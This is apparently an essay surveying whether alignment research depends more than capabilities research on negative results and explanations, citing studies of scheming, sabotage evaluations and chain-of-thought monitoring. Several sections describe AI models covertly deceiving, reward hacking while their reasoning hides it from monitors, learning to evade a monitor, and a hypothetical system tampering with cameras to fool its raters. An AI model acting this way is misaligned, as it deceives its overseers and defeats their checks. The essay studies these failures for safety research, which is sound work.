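# Does alignment research depend more than capabilities research on negative results and explanation?

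## What the claim says, and what counts as a negative result or an explanation

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend, and to check that they do. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems do more, or do the same things more cheaply. Both now mostly study large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they share many tools. But some researchers think the two fields need different kinds of evidence. They argue that capabilities researchers can usually tell whether an idea worked by checking whether a score went up, while alignment researchers often cannot and so have to rely more on negative results and on explanations of why systems behave as they do.

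The two definitions classify research by its purpose, and one piece of work can serve both purposes. *Defining alignment research*, which discusses the researcher Richard Ngo's attempt to separate the two fields, agrees with him that a lot of research is dual use. The difference is easier to see in the tests each field runs. In *Investigating models for misalignment*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that a capability evaluation tests what a model can do, while an alignment evaluation has to determine whether the model will misbehave when it gets the chance. AISI considers the latter a much harder scientific problem.

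### One study from each field

In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted a language model that could propose good changes to the recipes for training other language models. To test a change, they trained a small model once with the standard recipe and once with the change, and recorded each run's validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it did not see in training. They then subtracted the second loss from the first, and a positive difference meant the change had helped. This difference is the study's ground truth, which is a direct and trusted observation of the thing a study is meant to establish.

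Ground truth can be expensive, though. Training one model of 486 million parameters takes about 45 hours on a current graphics processor, and the team estimated that a training programme which ran every proposal would cost more than $16 million. They turned to a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what one cannot measure directly (or, here, cannot afford to). A second language model, supplied with records of real experiments, predicts how much each proposal would gain. The risk in this is visible from a line of their algebra. Averaged over the proposals that the model currently makes, and after some rescaling,

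real gain = predicted gain + error of the prediction.

Training raises only the first term on the right, so the model can drift towards proposals that the predictor overrates. With a fixed set of records, the predictor came to rank proposals worse than chance. The remedy was to actually run some of the top-rated proposals at intervals and add the measured outcomes to the predictor's records. After this change, the model's proposals for autoregressive language models (the usual kind, which generate text piece by piece) improved prediction by an average of 0.017 bits per byte on tasks kept out of training. Proposals from GPT-6-sol, a frontier model without access to the experimental records, improved it by 0.0065.

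The alignment study is OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a collaboration with the evaluation organisation Apollo Research. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The researchers could not measure hidden objectives directly, so as a proxy for scheming they counted covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. They then trained two models to read and reason about a short set of rules against deception before acting. They tested the models in more than 180 environments, which different researchers had built independently so that the tests would not resemble the training material. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

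That drop is roughly a thirtyfold improvement in the score. But OpenAI points out that the same drop would appear if the training had only taught the models to conceal their scheming better. Lin and colleagues can settle a doubt about their predictor by running the experiment, but OpenAI had no corresponding experiment because nobody can safely give a possibly misaligned system the opportunity to do serious harm and watch what happens.

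Whether a measure counts as ground truth or a proxy depends on the question, so the distinction doesn't cleanly separate capabilities research from alignment research. Validation loss is a proxy for whether a model will be useful to anybody, and many alignment questions have a plain answer. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* contrasts the case in which a human can read a transcript and judge directly whether the model misbehaved with the oversight of systems smarter than their overseers, where ground truth is unavailable.

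### Failure results and null findings

Researchers use "negative result" for two different kinds of finding. One is a failure result, a finding that a method does not do what it was meant to do, or stops doing it under stated conditions. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) reports a clear example. In the study, a very small model that answers questions using a search tool is trained by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. The study compares three ways of scoring the answers. The field's default, which rewards only answers that match the reference exactly, performed worst in every repetition at the same length of training. It performed worst even when the models were judged on exact matches.

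Lin and colleagues also report a failure. When they fine-tuned the proposing model only on past proposals that had worked, its average proposal for autoregressive models worsened prediction by 0.023 bits per byte, compared with 0.008 for the untuned model. Alignment research produces such results too. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), cites work by Baker and colleagues on reward hacking, which is scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the measure instead of doing the task. They found that training a model against the bad intentions visible in its written reasoning hid the reward hacking without removing it.

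A null finding is what researchers report when they look for a problem or an effect and don't find one. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a simulated AI company. Each model worked as a research assistant on tasks such as preparing training data or choosing a monitoring system for another model. Every task gave the model chances to sabotage safety research by doing the work badly on purpose. The team found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged a small share of the transcripts, but human reviewers judged the ones they read to be false alarms. Two of the models often refused the work openly, which the team counted separately from sabotage.

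A null finding is usually a disappointment in capabilities research, where it means a technique made no difference, but in alignment research it is usually the result everyone hopes for. Before releasing a model, a developer would like to be able to say that people looked for sabotage and found none. Such a result is much harder to trust than a finding of sabotage, because one clear transcript can establish that a model sabotages, while no number of clean transcripts can rule it out. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a tendency to sabotage might act on it only when highly confident of escaping detection, or after some trigger they did not test. They also found it hard to tune the grader meant to recognise sabotage, because they had no confirmed case of it.

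Anthropic had a partial check on its method, which the sabotage study could not have, when it searched its records for more cases like four known incidents. In those incidents, Claude models taking part in cybersecurity tests believed they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. The second stage of the search covered 9.2 million transcripts. It found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the four again does not show that the search would catch a different kind of incident.

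A null finding is evidence that a problem is absent if the search would probably have found the problem had it been there. Disagreements tend to be about how likely the search was to find it. A reviewer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, accepts Anthropic's conclusion that its model Mythos Preview has no unknown tendencies that would make it more dangerous, but bases this substantially on prior expectations. The reviewer thinks that Anthropic often used weak evidence to argue that its assessment would have caught such tendencies, and that the same gaps might invalidate assessments of later models.

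### What makes something an explanation

In this debate, an explanation is an account of the mechanism behind a behaviour that lets researchers predict what happens when conditions change. An account that fits existing results does not qualify until someone has used it to predict a new case or to work out what to alter to get a different result. It need not describe individual artificial neurons if a coarser account supports such predictions.

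The study of small search agents found that the default reward did poorly, but it did not establish why. The paper suggests that the cause has to do with how much scores vary within a group of attempts at the same question, and acknowledges that the experiments do not establish this. Readers therefore know that the default reward did badly with this model and this training material, but have little basis for predicting whether it would do badly with a model ten times the size.

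OpenAI's study contains a partial explanation. When the researchers removed remarks about being in a test from the models' written reasoning, covert actions became more frequent, and when they added such remarks, covert actions became rarer. From this causal finding, OpenAI predicts that models may scheme more in realistic situations that do not look like tests. On a separate set of conversations that resembled ordinary use of ChatGPT, the same training cut deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. The two measurements use different methods and are not directly comparable, but OpenAI says it does not fully understand why the reduction was not larger.

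Paul Christiano, in *Returning to ARC* (2026), describes the opposite case, a system that works but that nobody can explain. ARC, the Alignment Research Center, looks for mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do. A current model will solve a high share of a batch of mathematics problems. Anyone can measure that share by running the model, but nobody can derive it by analysing how the model works. Christiano complains that people who do not know why a network succeeds also do not know which changes in its inputs would make it fail. This may be tolerable for a developer who only wants a lower loss, because the next measurement will reveal the problem, but it is less tolerable where no such measurement is available.

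### The claim in three parts

The statement that alignment research depends more than capabilities research on negative results and explanation runs together three claims:

- Alignment research relies more on evidence of absence.
- Alignment research relies more on knowing where its methods fail.
- Alignment research relies more on understanding mechanisms.

Any one of these claims could hold without the others. If someone built a test for scheming that almost never missed a case, alignment researchers would still depend heavily on null findings, but they could trust them without knowing much about mechanisms. If ARC's programme succeeded, researchers might predict a model's behaviour from an explanation of how it works, and a long record of searches that found nothing would matter less. The claim about failures is perhaps the easiest to challenge as a comparison, because capabilities researchers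 need failure results too. Lin and colleagues, for example, had to know when their predictor would go wrong for their method to work. The claim therefore needs an argument that alignment researchers need failure results more.

All three compare the two fields, so evidence about alignment research alone cannot establish any of them. They concern what each field needs to justify its conclusions. The number of null findings or explanations each field publishes is a separate matter, which depends on fashion and on what journals and employers reward.

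### Why the question is practical, and who holds what

Developers and academics, including Lin and colleagues, now train AI systems to do research, and they favour tasks whose outcomes a computer can check. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a model trained on the measured results of experiments it proposed produced better ideas on average, but its best ideas did not improve, and it converged on two ideas. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) applies the approach to alignment, using ten known failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can score. By the paper's own account, these scores are only proxies for misalignment in deployment, and the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Such rewards may give no credit for a careful null finding, which leaves the score unchanged,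 and no extra credit for a correct explanation when a plausible wrong one scores as well. If alignment depends heavily on both, AI systems trained in this way could speed up capabilities work much more than alignment work.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that capabilities research can generally measure what it is trying to achieve, whereas alignment research must use proxies and then judge, without safe feedback, what they imply. Christiano thinks the root of the alignment problem is that neural networks are incomprehensible, and he wants explanations good enough to predict how a model will behave in new conditions. Carlsmith thinks that much alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science, as do parts of capabilities research, and that the serious difficulty is the conceptual work that no experiment can check in time.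 Others think alignment can have scores reliable enough to guide research, at least for failures that researchers have already described well. Still others expect the failures of deployed systems to provide the feedback that laboratory tests lack.

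## The argument that alignment has no safe way to observe success

A test is useful when its result is a good guide to what will happen in practice. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, argued that AI safety researchers may lack such tests. The essay is older than most of the experiments in this debate. In March 2023, MIRI, an AI safety research institute, published a reply to a draft of it.

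Karnofsky wishes that AI safety research were more like car safety research. Manufacturers crash test cars, and the results predict fairly well what a real crash would do. Drivers also try the cars in places with little traffic, where a steering fault will probably show up. If a fault gets through, the worst result is usually a handful of accidents and a recall. Karnofsky thinks most AI research works this way, since a developer can check how reliably a system transcribes speech before building it into a product. Some safety questions are just as easy to test, such as whether a chatbot uses toxic language.

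He gives four reasons why a good result might still mislead. A system may have learned to hide its bad behaviour, as Lance Armstrong hid his doping through seven Tour de France wins. It may behave well only while people have power over it, as King Lear's daughters did until he gave up the throne. Present systems may be too weak to show the behaviour that matters, so studying them may be like studying human medicine with only lab mice. Methods that work on systems of roughly human ability may fail on far more capable ones.

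The King Lear problem is the closest to the later arguments. Karnofsky compares it with the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars switched on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests and emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide on the road. He guesses that regulators found out by testing cars on real roads and working out how the cheating device operated. But there is no safe equivalent of the road test for an AI system that could disempower humanity.

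The lab mice problem has eased since then, as Karnofsky expected. He had written that few systems seemed to deceive their supervisors in the way he feared, but OpenAI was later able to count covert actions in its own models. The interviewer Robert Wiblin reports that Karnofsky now thinks safety work, which used to be frustrating and gave little feedback, has plenty of concrete projects. Researchers can see whether those projects succeed or fail without observing what a model would do with real power.

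### Direct feedback and safe feedback

Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note for colleagues on AISI's alignment team, describes the difficulty as a trade-off between direct feedback and safety. Feedback is direct when it comes from the outcome people care about, and the most direct feedback is often the most dangerous to collect. Giving a new drug to a patient shows whether it works, but the patient may die if it doesn't. A petri dish experiment endangers nobody, but the cells may not respond as a patient would.

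Griffin thinks capabilities research has options between these extremes. Suppose a company wants to train an AI system to be economically productive. It could reward the system for increasing the value of a virtual trading wallet, then of a real one, then of a whole company by any legal means. Each option is more direct than the last and carries more financial and legal risk, but the risk rises gradually. Even with the last option, an irresponsible company could probably try several times and learn from the results.

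Work that is hard to judge by reading it can also get feedback this way. A document about company culture is difficult to score, but the company can look at its profits afterwards. Similarly, a research idea that nobody can evaluate in isolation eventually improves benchmark scores or doesn't. Griffin claims only that collecting this feedback isn't the dangerous part of automating capabilities research, which might still produce a misaligned system.

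For alignment, the most direct experiment would be to deploy a misaligned superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human), observe the catastrophe and then correct the training. A safe alternative is that developers could reward research that looks good to human evaluators, but this might produce research that merely looks good. Griffin asks whether alignment has any option between these two that is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct. Medicine has such intermediate tests. Karnofsky points out that researchers test drugs in vitro, then in animals and then in people, and that each stage predicts the next reasonably well.

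Griffin connects the answer to two other disagreements, about how much experiments on current models teach us about superhuman ones and about how abruptly models will change. If each model differs only a little from its predecessor, experience with the old one is a fairly good guide to the new one. A reader of the note replied that progress has been rapid but very continuous, with smaller gaps between releases, and found this encouraging. I think it is only partly encouraging, because models that improve gradually can still become able to get away with serious harm for the first time, and their behaviour might change suddenly when they do.

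### How a wrong judgement could survive

Bowkis and colleagues develop the argument most fully, for a plan to automate alignment research. Under the plan, AI agents do a growing share of the research on whether the next, more capable agent is safe, and that agent then helps to assess its own successor. Each round ends in an overall safety assessment, a judgement from all the evidence of how likely a model is to be safe to deploy. Here it is the probability that the next agent is not scheming. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not sabotaging it, and argue that people could still confidently deploy a misaligned system.

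The argument starts from the premise that researchers have no safe way to observe whether alignment has succeeded, so they have to measure proxies. They test models for honesty, look for warning signs inside the network and try to provoke bad behaviour. They also experiment on model organisms, which are models deliberately given a flaw to test methods of finding or fixing it.

Bowkis and colleagues expect people to make mistakes when deciding what the proxies imply. They borrow a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks from Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. Crisp tasks, such as checking a mathematical proof, have clear criteria for success, while fuzzy tasks have none, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answers. Fuzziness alone does little harm, since people can reliably recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to specify how. Bowkis and colleagues are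 concerned about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on one model organism reveals about whether a different, more capable agent is scheming. Using many reviewers would not remove a bias they all share, though it would tend to average out random mistakes.

The evidence for this step is mostly historical. The paper treats nineteenth-century physicists' wide acceptance of the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, as a case of poor collective judgement. The example shows that able researchers can share a mistake for decades, but not how often alignment researchers misjudge their proxies or whether they usually err towards optimism. Carlsmith is more hopeful about experimental alignment work because people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science.

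The last step of the argument concerns correcting false beliefs, as physicists did when they abandoned the aether after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. The experiment was a null finding, since Michelson and Morley did not find the effect they expected from the Earth's motion through the aether, though their apparatus was sensitive enough to detect it. Physicists then had 18 years to work out what to believe instead, and the old belief did no great harm in the meantime.

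Bowkis and colleagues think this kind of correction works well where hypotheses are easy to test, as in physics, and less well in fields such as psychology. In alignment, an overly optimistic assessment could lead developers to deploy a misaligned system before anyone notices the error. That system might then help assess the next one. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the people or agents making these judgements need to get them right the first time. Capabilities researchers make fuzzy judgements too, but a benchmark usually exposes the bad ones within a few rounds of training. Others expect the failures of deployed systems to expose bad judgements in alignment as well.

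### Ten reassuring studies

An assessment can also go wrong when every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that the next agent is not scheming. A reader who treats the papers as independent would conclude that scheming is very unlikely. But all ten might rely on the same theory of why AI assistants behave as they do, and if that theory is wrong, they could all mislead in the same way.

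The paper gives no figures for this example, but some invented ones show how large the effect can be. Suppose each study has a 90% chance of a reassuring result if the model is not scheming, and a 30% chance if it is. Each reassuring result then triples the odds that the model is not scheming, and ten independent ones multiply those odds by 3^10, or about 59,000. Someone who began with a 10% probability of scheming (odds of 9 to 1 against) would end with about 2 in a million.

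Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared assumption is false, and that in this case a scheming model passes each study as often as a safe one. The chance that a safe model produces ten reassuring results is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, whether or not the assumption holds. For a scheming model, the chance is

0.8 × 0.3^10 + 0.2 × 0.9^10 ≈ 0.000005 + 0.07.

The ten studies multiply the odds of safety by only about 5 (0.35 / 0.07), so the probability of scheming falls from 10% to about 2%. That 2% is more than ten thousand times the first answer.

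| Reassuring studies | Factor if independent | Probability of scheming | Factor with 20% shared doubt | Probability of scheming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.6% | 2.1 | 4.9% |
| 3 | 27 | 0.4% | 4.4 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 243 | 0.05% | 4.9 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 0.0002% | 5.0 | 2.2% |

Further studies of the same kind would barely help, because they can never multiply the odds against scheming by more than 5 (1 divided by 0.2). Testing the assumption would help much more. If researchers could reduce the chance that it is false from 20% to 1%, the same ten studies would multiply the odds by about 100 and leave a 0.1% probability of scheming. Researchers could also base five of the studies on a different assumption. If each assumption had an independent 20% chance of being false, the ten studies would multiply the odds by about 24 and leave a probability of about 0.5%.

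Safety engineers have long studied this second approach. In *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) analysed how more than one line of argument can support a claim about software. They used a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of probabilities that records which claims depend on which. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that such networks could help with alignment evidence, but a network can only include dependencies that somebody has thought of. Some dependencies are obvious, such as two papers using the same technique, but others may appear suddenly. For example, if a new model learned to manipulate its own training, the argument of every paper that had assumed this was impossible would fail at once.

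Using AI systems as researchers may add another shared source of error. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data made little difference. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to make more similar errors, so better models may not solve the problem. Neither study tested alignment research, so the correlations there could differ.

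Leike replied to a similar worry in the comments on his essay *Alignment is not solved*. He expects a period in which humans still evaluate the important results of automated research, and thinks their feedback would let researchers adjust their prompts to avoid correlated errors. This would work for errors the humans notice. Bowkis and colleagues point out that human reviewers also share biases, and give reasons why errors in AI-written research may be harder to spot.

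Ignoring correlation can also produce underconfidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines a method for scoring safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The method leaves out correlations between claims, and it tends to give longer cases lower confidence even when they are just more thorough. If a conclusion needs two claims to be true and each has a 90% probability, treating them as independent gives 81%. If the claims are either both true or both false, the probability is 90%. Ignoring correlation produces overconfidence in the ten-paper example because each paper is meant to be a separate reason to believe the same thing.

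The reasoning about shared assumptions also applies outside AI. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), which considers the risks of particle physics experiments, argues that a risk assessment gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that its main argument is correct. Some critics worried that this might seem to prohibit everything, since nobody can completely disprove the risk of even dropping a pencil. The ten-study calculation suggests an answer. A factor of 5 is disappointing to someone who starts with a 10% probability of scheming, but it hardly matters to someone who starts at one in a billion. The example's force depends on how plausible scheming was before anyone ran the studies.

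### Whether negative results matter more

The calculation gives some support to the idea that worrying results are easier to trust than reassuring ones, but nothing so far establishes that alignment research depends more on negative results. With the same invented figures, a worrying result is seven times as likely from a scheming model as from a safe one, and the 20% doubt about the shared assumption reduces that factor only to 5.8. The same doubt removes about a fifth of the combined weight of ten worrying results, but almost all the combined weight of ten reassuring ones.

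This asymmetry comes from supposing that a false assumption makes a scheming model look safe, but tests can also fail in the other direction. An artificial scenario might provoke a harmless model into behaviour it would never show in use, and an automated grader might flag innocent transcripts, as happened in the sabotage study by Souly and colleagues. Once confirmed, a worrying result is easier to trust than a reassuring one, but it is hard to confirm that a model was pursuing a hidden objective.

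Even confirmed failures are not enough to justify deploying a model. If nine methods of preventing scheming have failed, that gives no assurance that the tenth works. A developer needs positive grounds for thinking that a particular model is safe, and null findings can provide some. The lack of ground truth therefore makes alignment researchers more dependent on null findings, but it also makes each one harder to interpret.

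The case for negative results is less complete, since capabilities researchers need them too. The argument that alignment research depends on them more also requires the premise that flaws in alignment methods are less likely than flaws in capabilities methods to be noticed unless researchers look for them.

### Other sciences that cannot observe their subject

One objection is that relying on proxies does not by itself set alignment apart, because many sciences make progress without directly observing what they study. Geologists have learned a great deal about the Earth's core, and astronomers about the centres of stars, by inferring what is there from measurements made elsewhere.

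Bowkis and colleagues accept that some of the problems they describe occur elsewhere, and name forecasting and safety cases as other areas where people must combine correlated judgements. They respond that alignment differs in what can happen after a mistake. A geologist with a wrong theory of the core can compare its predictions with the waves from the next earthquake and revise it without having caused a disaster. With a sufficiently capable AI system, researchers might discover the mistake only when it causes a disaster.

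This is a good reply, but it makes the argument depend on the harm a mistake could do and the lack of a safe way to discover it. Missing ground truth alone does not separate alignment from geology or astronomy. The argument therefore applies most clearly to systems that could do irreversible harm, and is weaker for systems whose mistakes people can survive and study. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues judged that misalignment in current models was often easy to catch, because the models' intentions frequently appeared in their written reasoning or their actions were obviously deceptive. They doubt that the methods researchers can test on such models will keep working on models that exceed human ability.

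## The argument that alignment must find out where its methods fail

If a method that works on present models may fail on more capable ones, it would help to know in advance when it will fail. Some alignment researchers therefore spend much of their time trying to break their own field's methods. The strongest version of their view is that the main product of alignment research is an account of the conditions under which each method fails. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* proposes experiments that would supply part of this account by tracing exactly when training makes a model generalise badly. The experiments would use cases people can check, to prepare for cases they cannot.

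### Proposing methods and breaking them

Paul Christiano has done a theoretical version of this kind of work. He invents a procedure for training an AI system, then looks for a plausible story in which it could produce a system that strategically deceives people and resists correction. If he finds one, he rejects the procedure and invents another, even if he has little idea how likely the story is to come true.

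Christiano's simplest example is a system that learns from human feedback. It watches the world through cameras and learns to predict the footage that its actions would lead to. People rate the predicted footage, and the system looks for plans that would earn high ratings. In his story, the system comes to understand the world better than its raters do. It then finds a plan to tamper with the cameras so that they show pleasant but false footage, which may look better than any real outcome.

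One possible repair is to train AI assistants that point out consequences the raters have missed. Christiano has a story in which this fails too, because the system's knowledge of the world is too complex to break into pieces that an assistant could handle. Another repair is to restrict the system to models of the world that people can understand. His first story of how this could fail was inconsistent, because it required the system to simulate physics in full detail, including the computer it was running on. He thinks a more complicated version avoids this problem.

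The main advantage of working this way is speed, since thinking of one failure is often easier than finding out how a method behaves in practice. But the standard is so strict that it rules out methods that would usually have worked. Christiano put the chance of finding a method that meets it at 25–50%, and expected that any such method would still need a lot of experimental work.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives another reason to collect failures. The company did not know how hard alignment would be and wanted to prepare for a range of possibilities. If alignment proves practically unsolvable, Anthropic sees its job as gathering as much evidence as possible that known techniques cannot prevent a catastrophe, so that the world stops building dangerous systems. Carlsmith similarly thinks automated alignment research would be worth having even if it could not solve the problem,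 because it could produce evidence of the danger.

Anthropic also warned that the worst case might look like the best one until very powerful systems exist. A developer could not then tell from good results which case it was in, and somebody would have to look for bad results. The company divides its alignment work into a "blue team", which develops training methods, and a "red team", which exposes their limits. The harder alignment turns out to be, the more it expects to depend on the red team. If alignment is fairly easy, it thinks the training methods may be its most useful work. Anthropic therefore supports the strongest form of the view only if alignment is hard, which nobody has yet been able to check.

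Anthropic later created an Alignment Stress-Testing team, led by Hubinger. *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* (Hubinger, 2024) introduced the team alongside a requirement for internal review in the company's safety policy. The team tries to show that the tests that decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, and the company's plans for acting on them, would fail. It does not run those tests itself.

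Such scrutiny can be useful even when it doesn't change the conclusion. Two teams reviewed a pilot safety assessment by Anthropic, and both agreed with its estimate of the risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence behind it. After drafting the assessment and working with the reviewers, Anthropic substantially revised its account of how a model might cause harm. It also changed its training, partly to make models' written reasoning reflect what they do more faithfully.

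### The comparison with cryptography

Cryptographers also trust designs that have survived attack, rather than relying on the designer's confidence. The designer of a cipher publishes it, other people try to break it, and it earns trust if it holds up for years. Christiano himself draws the comparison with cryptography. He suggests that in the early days of modern cryptography, researchers told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and these stories gradually became formal definitions.

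Semantic security is one of those definitions. Roughly, it requires that an attacker who intercepts an encrypted message can learn nothing new about its contents except their length. In an equivalent test, the attacker chooses two messages of equal length, receives the encryption of one and guesses which it was. The cipher is broken if any feasible strategy lets the attacker guess correctly noticeably more than half the time.

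Alignment researchers have no comparable definition of a break. Christiano acknowledges that nobody can make a story about the world fully precise, because too much happens in the world. Two researchers can therefore disagree about whether a story is plausible, or whether the behaviour in it counts as misalignment. Surviving attack is also weaker evidence that a method works, since the attackers may have been looking for the wrong thing. And AI developers replace their models every few months, while a cipher stays the same as people attack it, so researchers have to re-establish some of their trust in a method on each new model, even if it survived attacks on the last one.

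The comparison is more useful in narrower problems, where researchers can say in advance what a break would be.

### When written reasoning hides reward hacking

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can have a second model, called a monitor, read it for signs of misbehaviour. Baker and colleagues found that this stops working when developers train the model against the bad intentions that its reasoning reveals. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) asked whether monitoring can also fail when nobody puts pressure on the reasoning.

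They gave three open models three tasks. For each task they wrote a true reward, which matched the instructions, and a flawed reward, which favoured something else:

- The model had to answer within a word limit, and the flawed reward went only to answers that exceeded it.
- The model had to divide a score between two responses that people had liked equally, and the flawed reward favoured the one from Google's Gemini.
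- The model had to write a program, and the flawed reward went to programs that passed some of the tests but not all.

Yan and Hewitt trained one copy of each model on the true reward and another on the flawed one. Both copies received the same prompts, so the reward was the only deliberate difference between them. They defined failure as clearly as cryptographers do, counting an output as reward hacking if it did better on the flawed reward than on the true one.

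They scored the monitor with the formula

score = D × √(A × B).

A is the share of non-hacking outputs from the flawed-reward copy that the monitor correctly does not flag, and B is the share of all outputs from the true-reward copy that it does not flag. D is the monitor's detection rate for hacks, adjusted because honest programs sometimes fail a test by accident. The smallest model hacked the coding task 67% of the time after training on the flawed reward and 15% after training on the true one. Only about 78% of the flawed-reward copy's hacks, (67 − 15) / 67, are attributable to the flawed reward, so a monitor that flags 78% of that copy's hacks gets the maximum detection score.

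On average, the copies trained on the flawed reward hacked 87% of the time, compared with 5% for the others. The monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks. The table averages the results over the three models. Its last column gives the score after a remedy that Yan and Hewitt later tested.

| Task | Hacking after flawed reward | Monitor's score | Score with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit | 100% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
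| Judging responses | 98% | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Coding | 62% | 0.16 | 0.25 |

In the word-limit task, the models mostly reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote answers up to three times too long. In some coding runs, their reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". The monitor did better when the reasoning contained a draft of the program, because it could check the draft. So monitoring works when the reasoning contains something that predicts the rewarded behaviour, and rewarding only outputs does not ensure that the reasoning will contain it. Because detection stayed low throughout training, the study is better evidence that models can learn to hack without mentioning it than that they stop mentioning it.

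Yan and Hewitt based their remedy on noticing that the models reasoned mainly about what was in their prompts. They showed another language model some high-scoring and low-scoring outputs from the first round of training and asked it to describe what earned a high reward. They kept the description that most improved an untrained model's reward, then trained again from the beginning with this description in some of the prompts. They left the description out when updating the model, so that the model would learn to mention the reward unprompted.

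The remedy mainly made the hacking easier to detect. The monitor now detected 85% of the hacks, but the average rate of hacking fell only from 87% to 79%, and most of that fall came from one model on one task. The monitor also raised more false alarms, including some about correctly trained models in the judging task, whose reasoning now mentioned aiming for a tie regardless of the responses' quality.

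Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tested a fix for the kind of failure Baker and colleagues had found. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to pass the coding tests it could see while evading a monitor. The model then hacked 86% of the time, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the hacks. Next, they trained it to write more informative reasoning. Reasoning scored well if it made the model's output more probable than the model's other attempts at reasoning on the same prompt did. This stage used no monitor, so the model had no particular monitor to learn to evade. Hacking fell to 27%, and the monitor caught 37% of the remaining hacks, with few extra false alarms.

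This repair has a limit of its own. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) proposes the same kind of training and argues that models need not become unmonitorable under pressure, but also derives the equation

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y).

Here X is the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the output and Y whatever the monitor is meant to detect about the output, such as whether it is a hack. The left side measures how much the reasoning reveals about the output as a whole, and the training increases this total. The first term on the right measures how much the reasoning reveals about hacking. The total can rise while that term stays the same or falls, if the reasoning becomes more informative about something else. The paper can rule out a fall only by assuming that training adds information to the reasoning without removing any.

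### What a failed experiment leaves open

A failed prediction shows that at least one of the assumptions behind it is wrong, but not which one. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem. For example, when a monitor that reads a model's reasoning misses four hacks in five, the reasoning may contain no trace of the hacks, or the monitor may be too weak to detect them.

The usual reply is to change one assumption at a time, as Yan and Hewitt did with several. Replacing an older monitor with a much stronger one raised the average score by only 0.09, and not at all on the judging task. They also suspected that the contradiction between the prompt and the reward might be the cause, so they repeated the word-limit task without mentioning the limit. The average score hardly changed, from 0.21 to 0.19. One model's score did rise, because its reasoning listed so many topics to cover that the monitor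 could predict a long answer. Longer reasoning did not by itself explain the differences between models. The remaining explanation is that the reasoning often lacks the relevant information, though the results could still depend on an assumption nobody has thought to test.

Every science has this problem, but it is harder to deal with when researchers cannot safely vary the assumption that matters. Although alignment researchers can quickly swap one monitor for another, they cannot yet repeat the experiment on a superhuman model to see whether the result depended on the model's ability.

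A method can also seem to fail because it was tried badly. In early experiments, Yan and Hewitt put the description of the reward into every prompt. Nearly all the reasoning then mentioned it, whether the output scored well or badly, so the training had no signal to favour mentioning it. Leaving the description out of half the attempts solved the problem. If they had stopped earlier, they might have reported that describing the reward does not work. Anwar and colleagues note that earlier researchers got limited and inconsistent gains from rewarding models directly for being easy to monitor. They suggest that yes-or-no feedback may have given the models too little guidance on what to change. Like a null finding, a reported failure is only as informative as the work behind it, so readers need enough detail to judge whether a better attempt might succeed.

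### Whether failures carry over to stronger models

The models in these studies are much weaker than the best available ones, and a stronger model might fail in other ways. Like Bowkis and colleagues, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* points out that misalignment has so far been easy to catch.

The essay argues that studying failures in weak models could miss the most dangerous ones. A language model can imitate many characters, and training favours the ones that score well. A weak model imitates a superintelligent AI poorly, so training selects against that character. A very capable model might imitate it well, and a misaligned version of the character would be much better at hiding its misalignment. The essay proposes building model organisms closer to the hard cases, especially models trained to pursue goals over long periods, before such problems arise in ordinary training.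 Developers could still end up with methods that work only on the organisms they practised on, so Anthropic's stress-testing team has suggested keeping some in reserve to test the methods fairly.

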